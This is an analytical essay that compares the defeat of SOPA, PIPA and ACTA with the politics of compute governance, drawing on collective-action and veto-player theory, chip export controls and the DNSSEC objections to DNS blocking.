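# The defeat of SOPA, PIPA and ACTA and what it predicts for compute governance

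## Two bills, a treaty and the idea of governing compute

The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) were 2011 bills in the United States Congress that targeted foreign websites offering pirated films, music and software or selling counterfeit goods. The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty with a related purpose, negotiated by the United States, Japan, the European Union and eight other countries. All three had the support of powerful industries and governments, but they failed in the first seven months of 2012.

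Governments and researchers now propose to steer artificial intelligence by controlling the specialised chips it needs, an approach called compute governance. A group of states and firms that used chips to limit AI would be imposing a rule on people who had not agreed to it, many of them in other countries, as the backers of SOPA, PIPA and ACTA tried and failed to do.

### The bills and the treaty

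Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, introduced PIPA, the earlier of the two bills, on May 12, 2011. The Library of Congress' *Bill Summary & Status* entry lists 31 cosponsors. The list in the U.S. Senate's *Preventing Real Online Threats to Economic Creativity and Theft of Intellectual Property* (2011), the bill's full name, includes the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Marco Rubio and the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Al Franken. The Congressional Research Service's *Online Copyright Infringement and Counterfeiting* (2012) explains how the bill would have worked. The Attorney General could have asked a federal court for an order against the domain name, or web address, of a foreign infringing site, and then served that order on American search engines, advertising services, payment firms and operators of domain name servers, which translate web addresses into the numbers that computers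 use. Those companies would have had to stop dealing with the site or block users from reaching it. On January 20, 2012, after intense lobbying against both bills, the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, postponed the vote on cloture, the step that limits debate so that a bill can advance. The Senate withdrew the cloture motion three days later.

SOPA was the broader House version. Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, introduced it on October 26, 2011 with twelve cosponsors from both parties. ProPublica's *H.R.3261* lists 31 in all, 16 Democrats and 15 Republicans, while the Library of Congress' *Bill Summary & Status* entry for SOPA lists 23, perhaps because some members withdrew their names. SOPA would have applied to the same kinds of company as PIPA, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Stop Online Piracy Act* (2011) would normally have given them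 five days to act on a court order. It would also have raised criminal penalties for unauthorised streaming and for trafficking in counterfeit drugs. On the day Reid put off the Senate vote, Smith postponed the committee's work on SOPA until supporters and opponents could find a compromise. Neither bill reached a vote of its full chamber.

ACTA was a plurilateral agreement, a treaty that a chosen group of states negotiates outside the bodies open to all, such as the World Trade Organization. The governments gave their own history of it in the *Joint Press Statement of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement Negotiating Parties* (2011), released by the Office of the US Trade Representative. Japan proposed the idea at the G8 summit of 2005, Japan and the United States recruited partners from 2006, and formal talks ran from June 2008 to October 2010. Eight governments signed in Tokyo on October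 1, 2011, and the European Union and 22 of its member states followed in January 2012. The final text, in Global Affairs Canada's *Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement*, would have required each party to make sure that its own law offered effective action against infringement, on the internet as well as at the border. On July 4, 2012, the European Parliament refused its consent by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. According to the European Parliament's *Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA)* (2012), this was the first time it had used its power under the Lisbon Treaty to reject an international trade agreement, and the vote meant that neither the Union nor any member state could join.

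### Reaching people abroad through someone else

The American bills were a response to a gap in jurisdiction. Many of the sites that rights holders wanted to close were registered and run in other countries, where, as the Congressional Research Service put it, they "remain beyond the reach of U.S. courts". The customs enforcement agency, ICE, could already seize domain names, and between June 2010 and November 2011 it took 350 that it linked to piracy and counterfeiting. But it could seize only names registered in the United States, and a site that lost its name stayed online at its numerical address.

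SOPA and PIPA tried to close the gap by going through intermediaries, companies that others must pass through, such as internet providers, search engines and payment firms. The operator of a pirate site in another country might ignore an American judge, but the card network that processed its customers' payments could not. A control point is an intermediary or product through which a rule can reach many others.

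ACTA was aimed at governments. The Associated Press' *EU Parliament rejects ACTA anti-piracy treaty* (2012) reported that European officials maintained the treaty would change nothing in European law and would export the Union's strong copyright protection to countries with weaker safeguards. This plan was weak because the countries negotiating the treaty were mostly those that already cared about enforcement, so its reach depended on others joining later. At a symposium the day before the signing, the negotiators were already inviting other countries to consider joining.

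Legislators disagreed less about using intermediaries than the fight over SOPA might suggest. A rival bill, the OPEN Act, would have let the International Trade Commission, a federal trade agency, order a foreign site to stop infringing. Rights holders could then have used the order to make payment and advertising firms drop the site. The bill did not cover search engines or domain name servers. Congress was therefore partly arguing about which companies the law should require to act, and this mattered a great deal to companies that helped people find things online.

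### Compute governance

For AI, the proposed control point is the chip. Compute is the computing power, in chips and data centres, that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute governance means steering AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting that power.

An export licence is the plainest example. A company that wants to ship Nvidia's H200, a chip for AI work in data centres, from the United States to a buyer in China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. The bureau used to presume that it would refuse such applications. In January 2026 its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. The exporter must still meet conditions set out in a statement on the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).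 Among other things, an independent laboratory in the United States must have tested the product, and the Chinese purchaser must have compliance procedures that include screening its customers. The licence binds the seller, whom American law can punish, and so determines what a firm in Shanghai can buy. SOPA would have used payment firms in much the same way.

The American government's stated reason for these controls is national security. Researchers have made a wider case, most fully in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Its nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, a company that such rules would bind. The paper starts from the importance of compute to frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. The compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months and grew some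 350 million-fold over thirteen years, and more compute has reliably produced more capable models. The paper then argues that governments can control compute in a way they cannot control the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide, because they fill data centres and draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes. Owners can refuse access to their chips. Anyone can count chips and measure their speed, and a handful of firms dominate their production. Data and algorithms lack these advantages, since anyone can copy a downloaded paper at almost no cost.

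A pirated film has the same property, and Sastry and colleagues count intellectual property law among the tools that work imperfectly, especially across borders. If they are right, the coalitions of 2012 were trying to police a good that is harder to control than compute.

Several of the paper's proposals would limit AI directly. One would require more than one party to consent before a risky training run could go ahead. Another would put physical limits on how chips connect to one another, to prevent anyone from assembling an oversized cluster. Milder ideas include an international registry of chips and a duty on cloud companies to report very large training runs. The authors disagreed about which of these would be desirable. The paper also discusses objections at length. Controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power in those who run them. Better algorithms could let developers do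 more with fewer chips, and some dangerous systems may need little compute.

The word "governance" tends to blur two purposes, restricting foreign access to compute and limiting AI development itself. American export rules restrict what foreigners, above all Chinese companies, can obtain, but they do not cap what an American company may train at home. The closest thing to a domestic rule that Sastry and colleagues describe is a 2023 executive order that made developers report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations but did not cap them. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A coalition that wanted to limit frontier AI itself would have to bind its own leading firms as well as outsiders.

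### The question, and what failure means

An enforcement coalition is a group of states, firms or both that agrees to impose a rule on people or companies outside the group. The coalition behind SOPA and PIPA had money and sponsors in both parties. The coalition behind ACTA had a signed text, and its negotiating parties accounted for more than half of world trade. Both still lost to public protest and, in the American case, to opposition from internet platforms. Should a coalition to limit AI by controlling chips expect to lose too?

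Compute governance might be defeated for similar reasons. Like SOPA and PIPA, a rule on chips would work through large companies with their own lobbyists and customers, and like ACTA, a treaty on chips could come before a parliament that had little part in writing it. But few people will ever buy a data-centre chip. The United States made exceptions to its chip controls for consumer products such as gaming chips, so ordinary users had little reason to notice the controls, whereas anyone might notice a missing website. The comparison also depends on what counts as defeat, because enforcement measures can fail in at least three ways.

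A bill or treaty may never become binding, as happened with SOPA and PIPA. ACTA is a less obvious case, because its negotiators agreed on a final text and 31 states and the European Union eventually signed it. Mexico signed eight days after the European Parliament rejected the treaty, according to *Signing by Mexico on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2012). One supporter told the Associated Press that he expected the treaty to move ahead without the EU. This was legally possible, since ACTA needed six ratifications and nine of its signatories were outside the EU, but only Japan ratified it. The European vote alone therefore cannot fully explain why ACTA never entered into force, and the many signatures turned out to be weak evidence that governments would ratify.

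A rule can also pass and then not be obeyed. In 2006 Congress barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for unlawful online bets, and regulators then told banks and card networks to block those payments. The Congressional Research Service noted that by 2012 some members of Congress were calling the law ineffective at stopping millions of Americans from gambling online. This was critics' opinion, not a measurement, but chip controls face the same danger. American chip controls have been adopted, and their problem is compliance. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a further rule because Chinese companies could remotely use chips in other countries' data centres. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the aim is to prevent such arrangements from circumventing existing restrictions.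 The same rule added licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because chips might leak through them, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Finally, the aim of a defeated bill or treaty can still be pursued by other means. PIPA was a second attempt: the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a similar bill in 2010, but the full Senate took no action on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Legal Analysis of S. 968, the PROTECT IP Act*. Leahy introduced PIPA the following May. In Europe, David Martin, the member who steered ACTA through the European Parliament and recommended its rejection, said after the vote that the EU still needed other ways to protect intellectual property (European Parliament, 2012). If the coalition behind a defeated text achieves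 its aim another way, it has lost only a document and some time, and the protesters have failed. States that gave up on an AI treaty could likewise go on restricting chips through their own licensing laws.

### How much two or three cases can bear

SOPA and PIPA were national bills that one legislature could have enacted without any foreign government's agreement. Only ACTA involved a coalition of states, so there is only one case that shows whether states will stay united behind a rule of this kind. The two bills hardly count as separate evidence, since they had the same purpose and opponents and stalled on the same day.

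A worse problem is that people remember SOPA, PIPA and ACTA together because they failed. Generalizing from them risks what social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases by their outcome. To show that protest defeats enforcement rules, we would need to know how often such rules fail with protest and how often they fail without it. We can't learn either rate from a set of failures alone. Looking only at failures also makes everything they share look like a cause, including features that successful measures have too.

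The Congressional Research Service's survey lists laws on unlawful online activity that Congress did pass, including the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the gambling law of 2006, and two statutes of 2008, one on intellectual property enforcement and one on online pharmacies. From this list alone, a reader might conclude that online enforcement laws usually pass. The 1998 act required internet companies, in most cases, to remove infringing material when a copyright owner complained, and in exchange protected them from damages. SOPA's backers offered the platforms nothing that the platforms considered comparable. It would take closer study of the cases to tell whether this explains the different results.

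One defeat is enough to refute the belief that money and sponsors in both parties guarantee success, and a close account of how it happened can suggest what to look for in the politics of chips. Estimating a chip coalition's odds would also require studying the enforcement coalitions that won.

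## What theories of collective action predict

Theories built on other evidence can suggest which features of the three defeats mattered. The useful ones explain why some groups organise and others do not, how bodies with a veto stop a proposal, and how governments exploit companies at the centre of global networks. All but the work on networks, published in 2019, date from before 2000, so they could not have been shaped to fit SOPA or ACTA.

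### Why small groups out-organise large ones

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group usually will not act on a shared interest, even if every member is rational and would gain from success. This is because the benefit is a collective good, which everyone in the group receives whether or not they helped to obtain it. A taxpayer who did nothing to win a tax cut still pays less tax, so each taxpayer does best by leaving the work to others.

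Collective action is harder for larger groups. As a group grows, each member's share of the gain shrinks, so it justifies less effort. A few members are also less likely to have enough at stake to do the work for everyone, and finding the members and getting them to agree becomes harder.

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member would gain enough from a shared benefit to provide it alone. An intermediate group has no such member but is small enough for people to notice who is not contributing, and it may or may not agree on a joint effort. In a latent group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so the group acts only if there is a selective incentive, a reward or penalty that depends on whether each person contributes. He thought doctors joined the American Medical Association largely for its journals and its help against malpractice suits, and that its political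 power was a by-product.

The lobbies of Olson's day fitted this pattern. In an index of registered lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 of the 1,247 organisations represented business. Of the 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members. These figures count organisations and do not measure influence. Olson also argued that while a single industry is small enough to organise for a tariff or a tax loophole, business as a whole is a latent group with no special advantage on broad national questions.

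### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed rule would bring six firms $10 million each and cost 100 million users $1 each. The rule would do more harm than good, since the firms would gain $60 million and the users would lose $100 million. Suppose also that a $3 million campaign for or against the rule would raise or lower its chance of adoption by 50 percentage points.

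Someone with a stake of *v* gains by paying for a whole campaign if 0.5 × *v* is more than $3 million. For a firm with a $10 million stake, 0.5 × *v* is $5 million, so it would pay even if the other five firms gave nothing. This makes the firms a privileged group. For a user with a $1 stake, it is 50 cents, so the user would not pay for a campaign.

The users could cover the campaign with three cents each, and each would get protection worth 50 cents. But no one person's three cents would change the result, so each user does better by keeping the money. A user who gave $10 would fund 1/300,000 of the campaign and could expect less than 0.0002 cents in return. Raising the money would also cost more than the campaign. If it takes ten cents to reach each user and explain the rule, the organisers need $10 million before they can start. So the firms get their rule, although the users have more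 at stake in total.

Now suppose that all 100 million people use one website, a platform that would lose $20 million under the rule. Olson called a large company with a political interest all its own a "group of one". The platform would gain $10 million on average from a $3 million campaign, so it would pay for one without needing anyone's agreement. Its money alone would probably not defeat the rule, because the six firms have three times as much at stake and could outspend it. But the platform can also show every user a notice at almost no cost, which removes the $10 million obstacle, and a link in the notice can cut the work of protesting to a minute. If 2 percent of users follow the link, legislators receive 2 million messages, or about 4,600 for each of the 435 US House districts.

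Each user still stands to lose only $1, and a single message is still unlikely to decide anything, but protesting now takes almost no effort. Olson allowed for this case, writing that voting and signing petitions take so little that many people ignore the effort involved. He cited Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of the eighteenth century would not spend twenty shillings to restore their exiled royal family but would gladly vote for it.

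This alliance between the platform and its users is fragile. The six firms could pay the platform $20 million, or rewrite the rule to exempt it, and still keep $40 million. The platform would then have no reason to post its notice, and the users would lose again, although the rule would cost them as much as before. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, with its protection from damages, looks like such a bargain. A platform would also have the same motive and reach if the rule were good for users. A large number of messages is therefore evidence that a platform objected and many users believed it, but it does not show whether the rule was bad.

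### Why anyone joins a movement

Olson's argument is worse at explaining people who do more than click, such as those who march, give money to distant causes or campaign for years. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that his claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but people plainly do contribute. Olson conceded much of this. He wrote that his theory gave little insight into philanthropic and religious lobbies, and he left mass movements to psychologists because he associated them with alienated people and unstable countries.

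In a 1971 appendix, Olson defended his theory by adopting other scholars' idea of the political entrepreneur, a leader who organises a group because he gains something from doing so. He accepted that politicians may court unorganised voters, but argued that an entrepreneur can build a lasting organisation for a large group only with selective incentives. This amended theory fits a platform with $20 million at stake fairly well, because avoiding that loss is worth the cost of organising. It does not explain the marchers unless we suppose that they enjoy marching, and Olson warned that a theory that counts every act as rational cannot be refuted. His theory is better at predicting which groups will lobby for years than whether a crowd will appear in a given week.

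### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified proposals instead of groups, asking whether a policy's benefits and costs were concentrated on a few people or spread over many. He set out this scheme most fully in the last chapter of a book he edited in 1980. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he had sent students to study government agencies because he doubted economists' theories about them, chiefly the theory that industries capture their regulators. The examples in the table come from a teaching slide, Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

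| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest-group politics: organised rivals fight each other (telecommunications) | Client politics: the few lobby and the many hardly notice (rivers and harbours) |
| **Benefits go to many** | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against organised opponents (closing loopholes) | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise (welfare increases) |

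The rule in the worked example starts as client politics. The platform moves it closer to interest-group politics, and also acts as Wilson's entrepreneur by alerting users.

Unlike SOPA, a rule limiting frontier AI would benefit everyone if its advocates are right about the danger, while its cost would fall on a few chip makers, cloud providers and AI developers, a pattern called entrepreneurial politics. The film and music companies behind SOPA could pay for lobbyists out of their expected gains, but advocates of AI limits mostly cannot. They would have to win over the public, whereas SOPA's sponsors hoped it would not notice. Export controls that shield domestic AI companies from foreign rivals are an exception, since those companies gain directly.

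Critics can object that the categories depend on who is describing the policy. A film studio would say that piracy hurts thousands of workers and that counterfeit drugs endanger any patient, which makes the benefits of enforcement widespread, while an opponent would say that only the studios gain. An analyst who knows how a vote ended can then choose the description that fits. Wilson answered that he meant costs and benefits as people perceive them, and that perceptions can change, so the dispute over who bears the costs is part of the politics he was describing. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, also pointed out that Wilson's scheme classifies the change a proposal would bring, whereas Theodore Lowi's rival scheme sorts policies by how they use coercion. That helps, because people notice what they would lose compared with today. But because Wilson's categories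 depend on perceptions, an analyst still needs evidence of what people believed before the vote.

### Vetoes at home

A proposal with strong support still has to get past everyone who can block it. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Presidents, legislative chambers and the parties in a coalition government can all be veto players.

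Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a policy runs on a scale from 0 to 100 and now stands at 50. A chamber whose ideal is 70 prefers anything between 50 and 90 to the present policy, because those policies are closer to its ideal. If a president whose ideal is 55 must also agree, only policies between 50 and 60 can pass. Adding a third body with an ideal of 65 makes no difference, since it would accept all of those, but a body with an ideal of 40 would block every change. Tsebelis called the set of policies that can pass the "winset of the status quo". He concluded that policy becomes harder to change as veto players become more numerous, further apart and more united internally. He did not think this was always bad, since people who like the present policy will want it to be hard to change.

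The main objection is that a veto explanation is too easy to construct. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, Ganghof (2003) argued that researchers often infer what politicians wanted from the behaviour they are trying to explain. His example was a study of pension reform in which a powerful British government made concessions that the theory did not predict. The study then counted the government as several players, which made the concessions fit the theory. Tsebelis' own test, on labour laws in Europe, found that the most divided coalitions passed about one law fewer than single-party governments, but four unusual governments drove the result.

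Tsebelis set out fixed rules for deciding who counts as a veto player, and the findings of studies of Italian legislation, German spending and rich countries' budgets were consistent with his main claims. Ganghof replied that the measures of what parties wanted were too crude for such tests to confirm or refute the theory, though he still thought it had improved the study of institutions. Veto players are easier to identify for a bill or a treaty, because the constitution or the treaty's text specifies in advance who must approve it, but it is still hard to measure what those bodies want.

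Ganghof also questioned the assumption that a veto player accepts any improvement. Parties care about votes too, and may reject a policy they would otherwise welcome if voters would punish them for supporting it. In the example, a chamber at 70 that fears its voters might accept only policies between 62 and 78. It and the president at 55 could then agree on nothing, even though their policy preferences had not changed. Ganghof made this argument about opposition parties, but it also applies to any legislator with angry voters.

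### Negotiating at two tables

A treaty has to satisfy several countries at once. The political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) compared international negotiation to a game played at two tables. At one, a leader bargains with other governments, and at the other, with legislators, interest groups and officials at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that the people at home would approve a win-set. Governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap. The people at home can only accept or reject the deal, because any amendment reopens the talks.

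A narrow win-set can be useful in bargaining. During talks over the Panama Canal, American negotiators warned Panama that the treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. But a narrow win-set also raises the risk of what Putnam called involuntary defection, in which a government makes a promise in good faith and cannot keep it. In the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to go along. Inspections and other remedies for deliberate cheating do not prevent a parliament from rejecting an agreement.

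The win-set also shrinks when people at home would lose little without an agreement. If Putnam is right, European officials' assurance that ACTA would leave European law unchanged was also a weakness, because it implied that Europeans would lose almost nothing by rejecting the treaty. A treaty to prevent an AI disaster would have an advantage here, but only among people who believed the danger was real.

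Publicity tends to narrow the win-set further, because it draws in groups that care less about whether the talks fail. Putnam gave this as one reason diplomats value secrecy. Leaders can also use publicity to try to build support for an agreement, but this can fail. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson toured the country to build support for the Treaty of Versailles, and the Senate still rejected it.

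Putnam admitted that "metaphors are not theories" and left the mathematics to others. Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, found Putnam's account of ratification underdeveloped and proposed treating governments as agents who answer to particular groups at home. Milne (2011), in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, used archives from the Vietnam talks to challenge Putnam's theory. Putnam in effect replied that the two tables are a framework and that any testable version needs a theory of domestic politics. He and his colleagues then tried the framework on a range of negotiations in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (UC Press). The framework yields no forecast until someone specifies who at home must agree and what they stand to lose, and Olson and Wilson help to fill in both.

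### Control points in global networks

A government may not need other countries' agreement if it controls something they cannot do without. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions that applied to foreign companies, including some with no presence in America. The French finance minister objected that the United States was not the "economic policeman of the planet". The sanctions still affected those companies because they depended on a financial system centred on the United States.

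Farrell and Newman's *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) explains how such power arises. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whatever already has the most connections and because a service often becomes more useful as more people use it. Businesses build these hubs for profit, and governments later find that they can use them. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

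Besides authority over the hub, the government needs domestic laws and institutions that let it give the necessary orders. Farrell and Newman concluded that the United States and its allies could both watch and cut off users of SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment messages, as long as they agreed among themselves. On the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be shut out. SOPA would have partly filled that gap, for websites though not for whole states.

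The argument has limits that matter for chips. Trade in a commodity with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure does not produce hubs, and Farrell and Newman had only anecdotal evidence that supply chains behave as finance does. Their liberal opponents, notably Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected several hubs to develop and dependence to become more equal as the gaps between hubs filled. Farrell and Newman answered that major networks had become more centralised, since anyone leaving a hub must persuade many others to leave too. But they claimed this only for the short to medium term, and acknowledged that governments might overuse these tools and that their targets would respond. The disagreement is partly about how long hubs last, which may differ between payment networks and chip factories.

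### Five predictions

These theories suggest five conditions that each make an enforcement coalition more likely to fail, though none is decisive alone. Anyone deriving these conditions now already knows that SOPA, PIPA and ACTA were defeated, so those cases can illustrate the conditions but not confirm them. Cases from other countries and later years are a fairer test.

1. A coalition is more likely to fail when those who bear the cost are organised or can reach the public. The platform in the worked example had both advantages. The risk falls if the coalition compensates such opponents or exempts them, as the six firms could have done. A coalition that beat organised, uncompensated opponents with direct access to the public would count against this prediction.

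2. It is more likely to fail when its text must pass many veto points. Counting them is only a start, since a body that agrees with the others adds no obstacle, and a treaty may be able to take effect without every signatory. Few veto points also have a drawback. A rule that one agency can adopt alone is a rule that the same agency can relax alone, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did with its policy on chip exports to China in January 2026.

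3. It is more likely to fail when salience is high and opponents can frame the issue as a loss to ordinary people, as they did in the protest of January 2012. Legislators then risk votes by supporting even a text they like. The framing matters as much as the attention: if the public came to see AI itself as the threat, attention could help a coalition that wanted to limit it. Secrecy keeps salience low during the talks, but it also gives opponents a grievance once the text is public.

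4. It is more likely to fail when it needs states that it left out or coerced. A government that joins under pressure still has to satisfy people at home who had no part in shaping the text. Coercion can work when the coalition does not need the other state's consent, as the sanctions on Iran showed. Bringing more states into the talks reduces resentment but adds veto points, so a coalition that tries to escape this prediction may run into the second.

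5. It is more likely to fail when the control point is easy to route around. Here the danger is mainly that the rule passes and people evade it. What matters is how long a target needs to find a substitute and how much worse the substitute is. An easy detour can also hurt a rule before it passes, because opponents can argue that it would burden law-abiding companies and miss the people it was meant to stop.

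## How SOPA and PIPA were defeated

Patrick Leahy introduced his first bill against foreign pirate sites in September 2010. *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013) found that only one traditional news outlet covered it in the first two weeks. In January 2012, several million people phoned or emailed Congress in a single day to oppose the bills that grew out of it. The duties those bills would have imposed explain who objected, and the sixteen months between the first bill and the protest gave the objectors time to find an audience.

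### What the bills would have required

The 2010 bill, the Combating Online Infringement and Counterfeits Act (COICA), would have given the Justice Department a faster way to shut down pirate sites. Its successor, PIPA, largely spared the companies that issue domain names and put the duties on other intermediaries instead, according to TheDomains (2011), a trade blog about web addresses. Unlike COICA, PIPA also let copyright and trademark owners bring cases themselves. Owners could use court orders only against payment firms and advertising networks, while the Attorney General could also use them against search engines and internet providers.

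PIPA covered sites with no significant use other than committing, enabling or facilitating infringement. SOPA, as Lamar Smith introduced it, also covered a site whose operator had taken "deliberate actions to avoid confirming a high probability" that people were using it to infringe. Critics feared that services such as YouTube and Dropbox, which store whatever users upload, would have to police their users to avoid meeting that definition.

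Under the same version of SOPA, a film studio could write to a card network and allege that a site fell within the definition. The network then had five days to stop payments, and no judge had to review the claim first. The site could send a counter-notice, but a foreign operator who did so had to accept the jurisdiction of American courts. Anyone who knowingly made a false claim was liable for damages.

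| | PIPA, May 2011 | SOPA, October 2011 | SOPA, December 2011 rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet providers | Stop their name servers from leading users to the site, by the least burdensome feasible means | Block the site within five days, including by stopping its name from working | Block the site by the least burdensome means they choose |
| Search engines | Remove or disable access to the site | Stop showing direct links within five days | Stop showing direct links as fast as possible |
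| Payment firms and advertising networks | Cut off the site after a court order | Cut off the site within five days of a court order or a rights holder's notice | Cut off the site after a court order |

The blocking duty applied to household internet providers and to other online services that ran their own name servers, as the Center for Democracy & Technology noted in *The Stop Online Piracy Act*. The House bill also let the Attorney General sue anyone who knowingly offered a product designed or marketed to bypass a block.

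According to the Congressional Research Service, Smith's rewrite of December 12 dropped the private notices and the phrase about "deliberate actions", and excluded all American websites from the bill's reach. It also stated that providers had no duty to monitor their networks or to do anything that would impair the security of the domain name system.

### The rights holders' case

Existing law left rights holders with a real gap in enforcement. A website's host in another country can ignore a removal request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The act does not cover trademarks, so it does not help against counterfeit drugs, and it does not involve payment firms or advertisers. Film producers argued that piracy was destroying their ability to finance new work. They compared chasing individual sites to whac-a-mole, because each site that closed soon reappeared elsewhere.

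They also had answers to the charge of censorship. Courts have long issued injunctions against copyright infringement, and the bills required judges to follow the ordinary federal rule on injunctions, which normally gives the accused notice and a hearing. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, did not think shutting down a site devoted to infringement was censorship, though she stressed that the remedy had to be narrow. She approved of giving the strongest powers to the Attorney General alone, because the Justice Department would have to choose its cases and persuade a court.

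Supporters added that some of the same critics had predicted disaster from the 1998 act, after which the internet grew enormously. They had a point, since in November 2011 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group that opposed SOPA, credited the act's protections with making Google, Facebook and YouTube possible (CCIA's *Thai for Two?* (2011)).

The rights holders' figures were weaker than their legal case. The US Chamber of Commerce estimated that piracy of music, films, software and video games cost the economy $58 billion in output and more than 370,000 jobs a year. A report commissioned by NBC Universal attributed nearly 24 percent of the world's internet traffic to infringement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, considered piracy a serious problem but warned that its effect on the whole economy was difficult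 to measure. People who watch a pirated film spend the money they saved on something else, so a studio's loss is not an equal loss to the country. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, criticised the $58 billion figure in January 2012, and the technology site Techdirt reported his analysis as showing that SOPA would not save a single net job. This undermines the claim about national employment, but studios and musicians may still have lost money.

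Opponents accepted some remedies. CCIA agreed that cutting off payments and advertising could eliminate most major sites dedicated to infringement. It objected to making search engines and websites responsible for what others posted, and compared SOPA to a Thai law under which a website operator faced 70 years in prison over users' comments about the monarchy. The trade group had an obvious interest in a law that left enforcement to card networks, but its position shows how much of the bills the two sides could have agreed on.

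### Why blocking clashed with internet security

In May 2011 five specialists in the domain name system explained the technical problem in a white paper about PIPA. Crocker, Dagon and colleagues (2011), in *Security and Other Technical Concerns Raised by the DNS Filtering Requirements*, argued that the bill conflicted with DNSSEC, a set of security extensions that the Bush and Obama administrations had both promoted. The conflict arises in steps:

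1. A user types in a web address, say pirate.example. The user's computer asks a nearby name server, usually one that the internet provider runs, for the matching number. That server gets the answer from another server that the site's owner controls, and keeps a copy.
2. In the original system, the user's computer cannot check the answer. An attacker who slips in a false number can send a bank's customers to a fake bank.
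3. DNSSEC fixes this with digital signatures. The owner of a name signs its records with a secret key, and software that uses DNSSEC rejects any answer without a valid signature. Only the Senate's own staff, for example, can give a valid answer for senate.gov.
4. PIPA would have made the provider's server withhold the true number for pirate.example and send the user to a notice that the Attorney General had written.
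5. The provider does not have the site owner's key, so it cannot sign this substitute answer. To the user's browser, the court-ordered answer looks the same as a forgery, and the browser rejects it.
6. The provider could let the lookup fail and show no notice. But the browser then cannot tell whether a court, a technical fault or an attacker caused the failure.
7. If the browser responds to failures by accepting unsigned answers, an attacker only has to make a lookup fail to get a false answer through. Engineers call this a downgrade attack.

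A browser could also respond to a failure by querying a different name server, perhaps one abroad. That would be a sensible defense against an attacker, but it would also defeat the court's order. SOPA's clause on products that get around a block might then have applied, but only to a company that had designed or marketed its browser for that purpose.

Supporters replied that networks already filtered spam and malicious software without harm, and that engineers could change DNSSEC to remove the conflict. With the second reply, they conceded that the conflict existed in DNSSEC as it then stood. But the harm was mostly in the future because, as Crocker and colleagues acknowledged, few applications checked the signatures yet.

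Their other objection, which did not depend on DNSSEC, was that a blocked site stays online and users can reach it by changing one setting to choose another name server. Tens of millions of open servers were available, many outside the United States. After American customs agents seized rojadirecta.com, traffic to the site's Spanish address soon reached a similar level. That was a seizure rather than a block, but it suggests how readily determined users follow a site. Users who switched to unfamiliar servers would have exposed themselves to dishonest operators, and internet providers would have lost data that they use to detect attacks. Blocking was therefore a poor control point, because it was easy to evade and evading it made people less safe.

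The engineers were hard to dismiss as friends of piracy because they objected only to the bill's measures affecting the domain name system and supported its goals and other remedies. One of them, Paul Vixie, wrote on the internet industry site CircleID in October 2011 that all five owned copyrights and strongly supported property rights. Discussion of the technical question continued after the bills were defeated. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes et al., 2013), a draft from internet engineers, describes how various methods of blocking can conflict with the internet's design and harm bystanders.

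### How a small opposition grew

Technology news sites criticised COICA on the day Leahy introduced it, September 20, 2010. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, soon published a letter from 87 engineers who warned that the bill could fragment the domain name system. Demand Progress, a left-leaning campaign group, began a petition that eventually drew more than 300,000 signatures. On the right, the consultant Patrick Ruffini founded Don't Censor the Net and worked with Demand Progress for the rest of the campaign.

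The Senate Judiciary Committee approved COICA in November without holding a public hearing. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, then placed a hold on the bill. A hold is a senator's notice that he will object if the leadership tries to pass a bill by unanimous consent, the Senate's usual way of saving time. Sixty senators can still vote to end debate, but that takes days of floor time. The session was nearly over, and COICA expired when it ended.

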